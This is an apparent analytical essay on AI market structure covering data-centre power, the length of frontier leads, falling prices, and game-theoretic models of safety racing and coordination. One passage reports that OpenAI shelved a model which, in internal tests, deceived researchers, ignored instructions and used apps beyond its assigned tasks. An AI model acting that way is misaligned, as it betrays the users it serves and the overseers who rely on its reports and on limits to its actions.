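OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of power supported about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, Colossus 1 needs about a third of a gigawatt, and the 1.4 million H100 equivalents planned for Colossus 2 would need about 1.5 gigawatts, more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so Colossus 2 may need less.

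Other campuses are similar in size. Plans announced by the end of 2025 included 1.2 gigawatts for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, 2.2 gigawatts for an Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic, and at least 2 gigawatts for Meta in Louisiana. A new grid connection this large can take years, so Musk's company installed gas turbines in Memphis.

A final training run doesn't yet need the largest of these sites. If research takes half of OpenAI's compute and final runs take a tenth of that half, final runs use 5% of the year's total. A single three-month run using all of that compute would occupy 20% of OpenAI's chips and draw about 0.4 gigawatts. If the power for such a run tripled every year, it would outgrow a 1.5-gigawatt campus in about fifteen months, which is soon enough to matter to anyone planning a data centre now.

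### Whether sites limit the number of developers

A limit on the size of a site caps the largest training run that has to stay in one place, which could help smaller developers. A developer can still grow beyond that limit, because it can serve customers and run experiments from any number of sites. If no site could exceed 2 gigawatts, a leader with 10 gigawatts spread over many sites and a rival with a single 2-gigawatt campus could train equally large models, although the leader would have far more compute left for experiments.

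If the leader can join its sites together, it can put five times as much compute into one run as its rival can. Under the scaling relationship used earlier, in which error falls with the 0.1 power of compute, its model's error would be about 15% lower than the rival's. Better multi-site training therefore removes a limit on the largest developers.

A shortage of large sites affects when developers get power more than how many developers there can be. It could limit their number if each needed its own campus, but the 16 million H100 equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025 would fill about eleven campuses the size of the planned Colossus 2, which is more than the current number of frontier developers. A developer can also rent a campus, as Anthropic does. However, a developer that gets its power two years late has to compete using older or smaller models in the meantime.

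## How long a lead lasts

In 2026, most estimates put the best open-weight and Chinese models four to eight months behind the best public American ones. The value of such a lead depends on how quickly the price of a given ability falls. AI that speeds up AI research could change both the length and value of a lead.

### How far behind the followers are

Most of these estimates come from Epoch AI and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The last row of the table is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings. "Cyber" means finding and exploiting weaknesses in software and networks. Z.ai developed both GLM models.

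| Followers | Ability tested | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
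| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The lag shows no clear trend. UK AISI had earlier measured a cyber lag of six to ten months, so followers have gained ground on its tests. Epoch AI's figure for the open-weight lag rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind.

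Epoch AI bases its estimate of a four-month lag on a day-by-day comparison. For each day, it takes the open-weight model with the highest score on its capabilities index, finds the last date on which no model was significantly better, and counts the days since. To test significance, Epoch redraws the benchmark scores at random many times and recalculates the index. An open model has caught up with an older leader if it wins in at least 5% of the redraws. This test is generous, and the lag rises to six months if Epoch requires the open model to have the higher estimated score.

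The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the leading score rises by 14 points a year. Dividing the gap by that rate gives a third estimate of the lead, about seven months. The same data can therefore give estimates from four to seven months, depending on the method.

A follower's lag is hard to measure partly because developers release models in jumps. Suppose the leaders released a model scoring 150 in January and one scoring 155 in May, and a follower reaches 152 in September. The follower is eight months behind if we count from the January model and four if we count from the May model. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines through the scores. A straight line between the two leading models passes 152 in the second half of February, which makes the lag a little over six months.

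The gap can look much smaller as a percentage. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index found the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March. But 8 points on an index where the leaders score about 156 is also only 5%, and the leaders take seven months to gain that much.

### Why the real gap may be longer

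Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it did much worse than the best models in the cyberattack tests reported a week later in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 tasks that involved attacking the software inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

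The size of the gap depends on the work. Kimi K3 may seem as good as a leading model to someone who wants a web page, but it will be much worse for long, difficult technical work. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones.

Leading developers also have stronger models that they haven't released, which Epoch AI attributes to safety, commercial and competitive reasons. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plot one such internal model from OpenAI alongside its public ones. Comparisons of public models miss this part of a lead:

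actual lag = public lag + time the leader holds its model back − time the follower holds its own back.

If a leader keeps a model internal for three months, a follower keeps its own internal for one month, and the follower's release comes four months after the leader's, the actual lag is six months. Outsiders rarely know how long developers hold models before release, and these times have probably changed from one model to the next.

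### How followers catch up

The cheapest way to catch up is to read what the leaders publish. Developers who read about a successful training method can skip the failed experiments that came before it. Leaders know this, and some now treat even a progress chart as sensitive. When OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text, its chief scientist acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

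Staff who change employers bring knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a huge training run stable. This knowledge is most useful when the new employer has enough chips to apply it.

Followers can also learn from the leader's product. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. If a weak model solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts, its developer would have to generate about that many to get one good training example, while the stronger model may give a good answer the first time.

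A follower can't distil a model it can't use, so holding a model back delays distillation as well as sales. A leader can also block suspicious accounts or show only a summary of the model's reasoning. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The site suggests that Kimi K3's poor cyber results support the charge, but they are weak evidence, because a decision to concentrate on coding and chat could also produce a model that is good at common tasks and poor at attacks on browsers.

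Followers also don't need a new base model for every release. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3, announced in August, used the same base model as GLM-5.2 from June and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, comes after a model has learned to predict text. A follower can therefore improve its model within two months without paying to train a new base model, the most expensive stage, though an old base model will presumably limit further gains at some point.

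Cheaper computation helps developers who come later. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Chinese developers still have far fewer chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world.

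### What last year's best model is worth

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

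Suppose a developer charges $1 for a task that only its new model can do, and running the model costs 25 cents, which gives the 75% gross margin in Amodei's example. If the price of the same ability falls 13-fold in a year, the task will then sell for less than 8 cents. Unless the developer finds a cheaper way to run the old model, it would lose about 17 cents on each sale, and the model would be worth nothing as a product.

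The price falls below the running cost after about six and a half months. If sales stay constant until then, the model's lifetime gross profit equals two and a half months of profit at the launch price. Patel similarly suggests that a developer would keep its margin for about two months if it stopped training. The best model may lose value even faster. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition removes it.

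Prices fall much more slowly by another measure. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted index from the posted prices of 3,208 models. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved each year. At that rate, the model in the example would stay profitable for nearly two years. The difference is probably partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest option at each moment, while Zhu's index also includes models that a buyer looking for the lowest price would never choose. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more text for each task.

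Both sets of results depend on benchmarks. When Zhu left out benchmarks that models might have seen in training, the models' ranking hardly changed, but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year. The 13-fold figure therefore better reflects the lead's value for customers who look for the cheapest adequate model than for those who stay with one supplier.

Followers don't necessarily win the market when prices fall. OpenAI, for example, made both o3 and the model that undercut it. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) infers that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leaders' own models are getting cheaper too. But a leader still has to spend money replacing its product to keep its customers.

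The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that by August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. If this is right, Anthropic will soon need customers to pay for harder tasks.

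### When a small lead grows

All of this assumes that followers keep learning from the leaders at roughly the present rate. The main reason to doubt it is the feedback loop from AI-assisted research that Korinek and Vipra described, which could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close.

A simple example shows when this happens. Two developers each gain 10 points of capability a year from their human researchers. AI adds s points a year for every point of capability that a developer has above a common starting level. The follower also closes a share k of the gap each year by imitation. The human contribution is the same for both, so it cancels out, and

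next year's gap = (1 + s − k) × this year's gap.

The gap widens if s is larger than k and closes if s is smaller. In the table, the leader starts 10 points ahead. The lag in months is the gap divided by the leader's current rate of progress.

| Case | Gap after 3 years | Lag at the start | Lag after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps a little (s = 0.2), imitation (k = 0.5) | 3.4 points | 10 months | 2.0 months |
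| AI helps a lot (s = 0.8), imitation (k = 0.5) | 22 points | 6.7 months | 2.5 months |
| AI helps a lot (s = 0.8), no imitation | 58 points | 6.7 months | 6.7 months |
| As above, but AI helps the follower half as much (s = 0.4) | 75 points | 6.7 months | 8.6 months |

A lead can therefore grow in points while it shrinks in months. In the second row, the gap more than doubles, but the leader is progressing so fast that the follower needs less time to reach the same level. Even without imitation, a follower with equal resources stays the same number of months behind, because it goes through the same acceleration later. The lag in months grows only when the follower makes less progress with the same AI, for example because it has fewer chips.

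The gap in points may matter more for the number of developers. If six months of progress comes to separate a model that assists engineers from one that replaces a whole department, few customers will want the older model, and the follower may run out of money before its own progress accelerates.

Automated research could also reduce k. Competitors cannot distil the leader's best model if the leader uses it only for its own research. And when AI agents do most of the work, a departing employee may know less that would help a competitor.

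### Research for hire

The opposite argument is that automated research makes it easier for anyone to build a frontier model. A newcomer now has to hire people with rare skills. If AI can do their work, the newcomer could instead rent agents from a leading developer or run an open-weight model, either of which would be perhaps half a year out of date. This would weaken the skill barrier in Amodei's forecast.

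The argument works only if skill is what newcomers lack. Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Suppose two developers have equally good agents, but one has enough compute for 1,000 experiments a month and the other for 50. The second can choose its experiments well, but it will still learn less. Automated research would then make skill less of a barrier and compute a more important one. A leader could also refuse to rent out its best research agents, or sell access to them only after using them itself for several months.

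### Signs of faster research

The best public evidence on the pace of research is OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any post-training:

loss = −(average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own computer code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next piece rose from 37% to 47%.

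Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left the internal model out of the calculation. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old pace and takes about one year at the new pace. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the new pace, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months.

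The acceleration is consistent with AI speeding up research, but it has other possible causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, progress should slow once OpenAI has used up that backlog. A few models released over several months are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

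It is also unclear how much the lower loss has improved finished models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no similar break in trend. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out everything a model learns in post-training. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI.

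Neither record shows whether the gap between developers is growing. If OpenAI's faster progress were already compounding, its public models should be increasingly ahead of its rivals', but Anthropic's best public model still ranked above them on Artificial Analysis's index in November. Unreleased models could compare differently.

Anthropic evidently takes the possibility seriously. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that its models would do the research that produces their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A prospectus has to warn investors about nearly every risk, so this is better evidence of Anthropic's aims than of what would happen to a developer that failed to close the loop. Kaplan writes that developers must not run such a loop without human oversight, and time spent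 on oversight would reduce s.

### Whether agents let a firm grow without limit

Even a large lead in research would not leave a single developer if firms became too hard to run as they grew. In the first section's second example, a complexity cost rose with the square of a firm's size, so two firms were cheaper than one once the market passed about 141 million subscribers. If AI agents did much of the work of coordinating the firm and cut that cost to a quarter, one firm would remain cheaper up to about 283 million subscribers. If they removed the cost entirely, there would be no such limit.

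Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, include firm size and market power among the questions that AI agents raise for economists. Part of their analysis suggests that a firm that replaced its managers with agents would still have to check the agents' work. An employer can't write a contract that covers every situation, so employees have room to pursue their own aims. Hadfield and Koh compare this to the difficulty of specifying what an AI agent should do, which means that a developer can't be sure what aims its agents are pursuing.

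Mistakes may also add up differently in a firm run by AI agents. Discussing agents that shop for people, Hadfield and Koh explain that errors leave market prices undistorted only if they are independent and average out to zero, and no single buyer has much effect on prices. The same reasoning applies inside a firm. Ten thousand employees will misunderstand an instruction in different ways, and some will notice the problem, but ten thousand copies of one model may all misunderstand it in the same way. A very large firm run by agents might therefore have lower everyday costs than a human one but a greater risk of failing all at once.

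## Whether more developers means more racing on safety

A developer races on safety when it cuts safety work or time to keep up with or get ahead of a rival. In some models of AI races, each new developer adds to the pressure to do this, as many people expect. In others, the danger depends more on how close the leaders are and how much a lead is worth than on the number of developers.

### Racing to the precipice

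In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

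A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

The size of μ determines how much a team can gain by dropping precautions, compared with what it can gain from greater capability. At μ = 1, dropping all precautions improves a team's score as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. At μ = 4, it improves the score only a quarter as much as that increase in capability would.

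Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises that chance by x/μ. Winning is worth es more than losing, so the team gains esx/μ. But it also loses x/n, because its AI is now less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at

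s = μ/(en), or s = 1 if that is lower.

If each team knows only its own capability, the result is s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones.

If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win also gives the second team 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so it has no reason to undercut the leader. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would undercut it.

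### Two teams and five

The table gives the probability of disaster at e = 0.5, calculated from these formulas.

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

When cutting corners on safety gives a team a large advantage (μ = 1), five teams are more dangerous than two in every setting. When it gives a smaller one (μ = 4), having more teams increases the danger greatly if capabilities are public and reduces it slightly if they are private.

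With private information, a team with four rivals cuts safety if its capability is below 3, compared with 1.5 for a team with one rival. But the best of five teams usually has a high capability, so when the winner cuts safety, it cuts less. The average risk in those cases is 17%, compared with 33% for two teams. Five teams are safer than two when μ is above about 3.8.

With public information, the number of teams matters only because it affects the leader's lead over the second team. With two teams and μ = 4, that lead averages 1.33, and in 23% of races it is below 0.5, the point at which the leader starts cutting safety. With five teams, the lead averages 0.67 and is below 0.5 in 49% of races. For a given lead, the danger is the same regardless of the number of teams, so a new team that ends up in tenth place does not change the danger.

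By this reasoning, most of the sixteen developers on Artificial Analysis's chart add little to racing at the front. The small gaps between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are more worrying. But the teams in this model race only once, while real developers compete again with every new AI system. The model also allows only the winner to cause a disaster.

### When the best team doesn't always win

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. If k₁ and k₂ are their capabilities minus their safety levels, the first state wins with probability

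1/(1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

Here e is about 2.718, and m measures how decisive the race is. If the first state's score is 0.5 higher, it has a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99% chance when m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more from a small improvement in its score.

Armstrong and colleagues warned that teams may become more dangerous as they learn about one another. But in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Public information is safer than private information in this model unless the race is highly decisive.

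A race can be more dangerous when one side is further behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race between two states in which the one behind can wait and learn to use the technology more safely. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, it uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But if they are bitter enemies and the one behind is fairly capable, it may gamble on a risky version to get ahead, and catching up would then reduce the danger. A developer a few months behind the frontier could be in this position if it thought the next model would decide the contest.

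### What patent races add

Economists have studied similar incentives in patent races, where the first firm to make an invention takes the prize. Even there, the effect of the number of firms was unclear. Glenn Loury found in 1979 that each firm spends less on research as more firms enter, although the invention arrives sooner. A year later, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde assumed that firms pay for research as they go, instead of all at once at the start, and found that each firm spends more as more firms enter.

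In these early models, firms chose their spending once. Later models let firms watch each other's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists the main themes of these later models as preemption, leapfrogging and the discouragement of laggards. A firm that is far behind may give up, which lets the leader reduce its effort. Firms have the most to gain from extra effort when they are level.

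In the formula from Emery-Xu and colleagues, a small increase in a competitor's score raises its chance of winning, p, in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when two rivals are level and 0.09 when one has a 90% chance, so extra speed is worth nearly three times as much when they are level. AI developers that are behind have been harder to discourage than this might suggest. SpaceXAI went from well behind to near the front within a few months in 2026, and a leader that knows this can happen has less reason to relax.

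The risk of disaster can also slow a race. Fudenberg and Koh's model always has two firms. Safety research improves at a fixed rate, and the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits rises as their capabilities get further ahead of safety. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. If it is high enough, holding back is in each firm's interest. At levels in between, either outcome is possible.

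### Models that vary the number of developers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compared different numbers of developers. Each developer divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. A catastrophe at one destroys the value of every developer, and reaching highly capable AI early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. In the main case, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival to the prize by 2.5.

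A developer slows down only if the delay reduces the danger enough to make up for what it loses. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe. With N developers, one more month of delay must reduce this by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term rises with N because each developer counts only its own share of the danger. The second rises because there are more rivals to take the prize from.

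| Developers | Reduction needed per month of delay | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.083 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.106 | 95% | 81% |

The direction of the effect in this table is more informative than the levels, which are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three developers would spend half their compute on capability research. Gan assumes that adding developers doesn't change the industry's total hazard at any given pace, so all of the increase comes from stronger incentives to hurry.

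How much a lead is worth matters about as much as the number of developers. In Gan's model, halving κ while keeping three developers lowers the probability of catastrophe to 49%, slightly below the 53% for two developers with the original κ. Fast followers could have this effect by making a lead less valuable. In an ideal case where every developer publishes its findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, so there is no incentive to race.

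Adding developers doesn't always make each one hurry more. When Gan instead gives each developer a fixed hazard of its own, the incentive from the prize is strongest with three developers and weaker with four or five. Total danger still rises as the number of developers goes from one to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong. Even if competition led none of them to cut safety, and each independently had a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 6% with three developers and 18% with ten.

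*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result by dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Each firm then puts more of its share into speed and less into safety. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect the outcome to be worse than nothing. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

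Competition can also delay a release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a model in which a firm may wait to learn from a rival's experience with a risky product. In this model, firms release too early when being first is valuable, and this is more likely if their technologies are similar. The leading AI models are probably similar enough for this to be a concern, since their developers use much the same methods.

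Requiring more safety work doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to race. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the three developers increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe still falls, but only to 54%. Stafford and colleagues warn that safer technology can increase the danger if it encourages states to use riskier versions they would otherwise have avoided.

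### Evidence from experiments and other industries

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 172 pairs of people run a simple race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices had a higher immediate payoff but raised the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

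The researchers had expected players to choose safety more often at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

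This supports the idea that people respond more to rivals and to their own position than to the size of the danger. But the findings are exploratory and need to be confirmed by another experiment, and every race had exactly two players. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races with real stakes among structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and get most of the credit if they publish first. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and researchers worked out their shapes faster but less accurately. The effect was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that the race was at least partly to blame.

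Competition has had opposite effects in two industries with limits on prices. In New York State, Victor Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. In England, Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper studied a 2006 reform that gave patients more choice of hospital, and found that death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition.

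The difference is probably in who bears the harm. A driver wants the car to pass, and other people breathe the exhaust, whereas a patient wants to survive and so has a strong reason to choose a better hospital. Competition between AI developers should therefore improve the kinds of safety that customers notice, such as whether an agent deletes their files, but it gives much less protection against dangers to everyone else.

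Drug companies compete hard to be first, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to approval rules, legal liability, and doctors and insurers who prefer proven medicines. These pressures are much weaker in AI, and customers struggle to judge how safe a model is. The drug industry is therefore evidence that an industry can have both many competitors and high safety standards, but mainly when outsiders enforce those standards.

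### Two decisions by OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, even though it was in a close race with Anthropic. The company confirmed that it held the model back because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

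*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the model because, in internal tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had been releasing models quickly until then. GPT-6 Astra came out earlier that month, and two smaller models followed the week before the cancellation.

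This is good evidence that a close race doesn't always force a developer to release whatever it has. But customers would have noticed the faults, and few businesses want an agent that lies to them and uses their apps without permission. OpenAI also lost fairly little by holding the model back, because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by the middle of November.

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is an example of the reverse. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet its launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that competition played a part but doesn't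 prove it.

OpenAI was in a close race both times, so the closeness of the race alone can't explain why it behaved differently. The kind of risk may matter more. The 2024 tests were for rare dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that an ordinary customer would never notice. Two decisions by one company are too few to confirm this, but they fit the evidence from garages and hospitals.

In April 2025, OpenAI also updated its safety framework to say that it might relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. This policy resembles the behavior of the players in the experiment who were more likely to choose unsafe development after an opponent had done so.

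### Whether rivals can raise each other's standards

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a developer can start a "race to the top" by showing that a safer product can succeed. Competitors would then copy its safety practices to keep their customers and staff. If this works, adding a careful developer could make the others safer.

The best evidence for this is the spread of safety frameworks, in which developers state what tests and safeguards they will require as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks.

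But the Seoul promises came at a meeting organised by governments, so competition may not have been the main cause. Publishing a framework also costs a developer much less than delaying a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence that these work in the long term is limited. The same report warns that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against faster competitors.

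Anthropic's history also complicates the argument. It became a leading developer in order to influence the others. Its example may have improved their safety practices, but its models have given them another reason to hurry. Nobody can observe what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic.

There is some theoretical support for a race to the top. According to UChicago News, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that the response depends on how many there are. When one developer slows down slightly in an otherwise level race, the others follow only if the prize is more than

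N(N − 2)

times the value that each developer would have without it. With two developers this is zero, so the other one always slows down. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times that value, and with five, more than 15 times.

Much of this is explained by how close the race is. If one of two evenly matched developers slows down, the race becomes less close and the other gains less from extra speed. With five evenly matched developers, each has a 20% chance of winning. If one slows down, the other four's chances rise towards 50%, where extra speed is worth most, so they may speed up unless the prize is large enough to make them more cautious.

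Even when the others follow, one careful developer may not achieve much. In Gan's main case, one of three developers cuts its capability research from 50% of its compute to almost nothing, and the other two respond by cutting theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three cut their capability research to almost nothing, it would fall to 6%.

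## Whether a few developers can agree to slow down

In Gan's model, developers that slow down together reduce the danger much more than one that slows down alone. But each could gain by breaking an agreement to slow down while the others kept it. Economists have mostly studied this problem in cartels, whose members agree to keep prices high but are each tempted to undercut the rest.

### How many firms can hold a cartel together

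Suppose n firms with identical products charge the monopoly price and share a profit of π in each period, so each earns π/n. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole of π once. The others then abandon the agreement, the price falls to cost, and nobody earns anything afterwards. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of next period's profit. Keeping the agreement forever is worth

(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/[n(1 − δ)].

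This is at least as much as the one-time gain of π if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

More members make cheating more tempting, because each has a smaller share to lose and more to take from the others. The effect is weaker in Cournot competition, where a cheater can't capture the whole market and the others respond by going back to ordinary competition instead of starting a price war. The last column assumes a straight-line demand curve.

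| Firms | Each member's share | Lowest δ, price competition | Lowest δ, Cournot competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

### From prices to pace

A period in this formula is the time the other members need to discover cheating and respond. Cartel members can often see each other's prices, but a developer could train a stronger model in secret and use it only for its own research. Suppose developers value a dollar a year from now at 80 cents. If discovering cheating takes three months, δ is about 0.95 and the first formula allows up to 18 members. If it takes a year, the limit is five, and if it takes two years, the limit is two.

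The gain from cheating may also last. Suppose a cheater keeps a share w of the industry's profit forever, even after the others have gone back to racing. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)/(1 − w).

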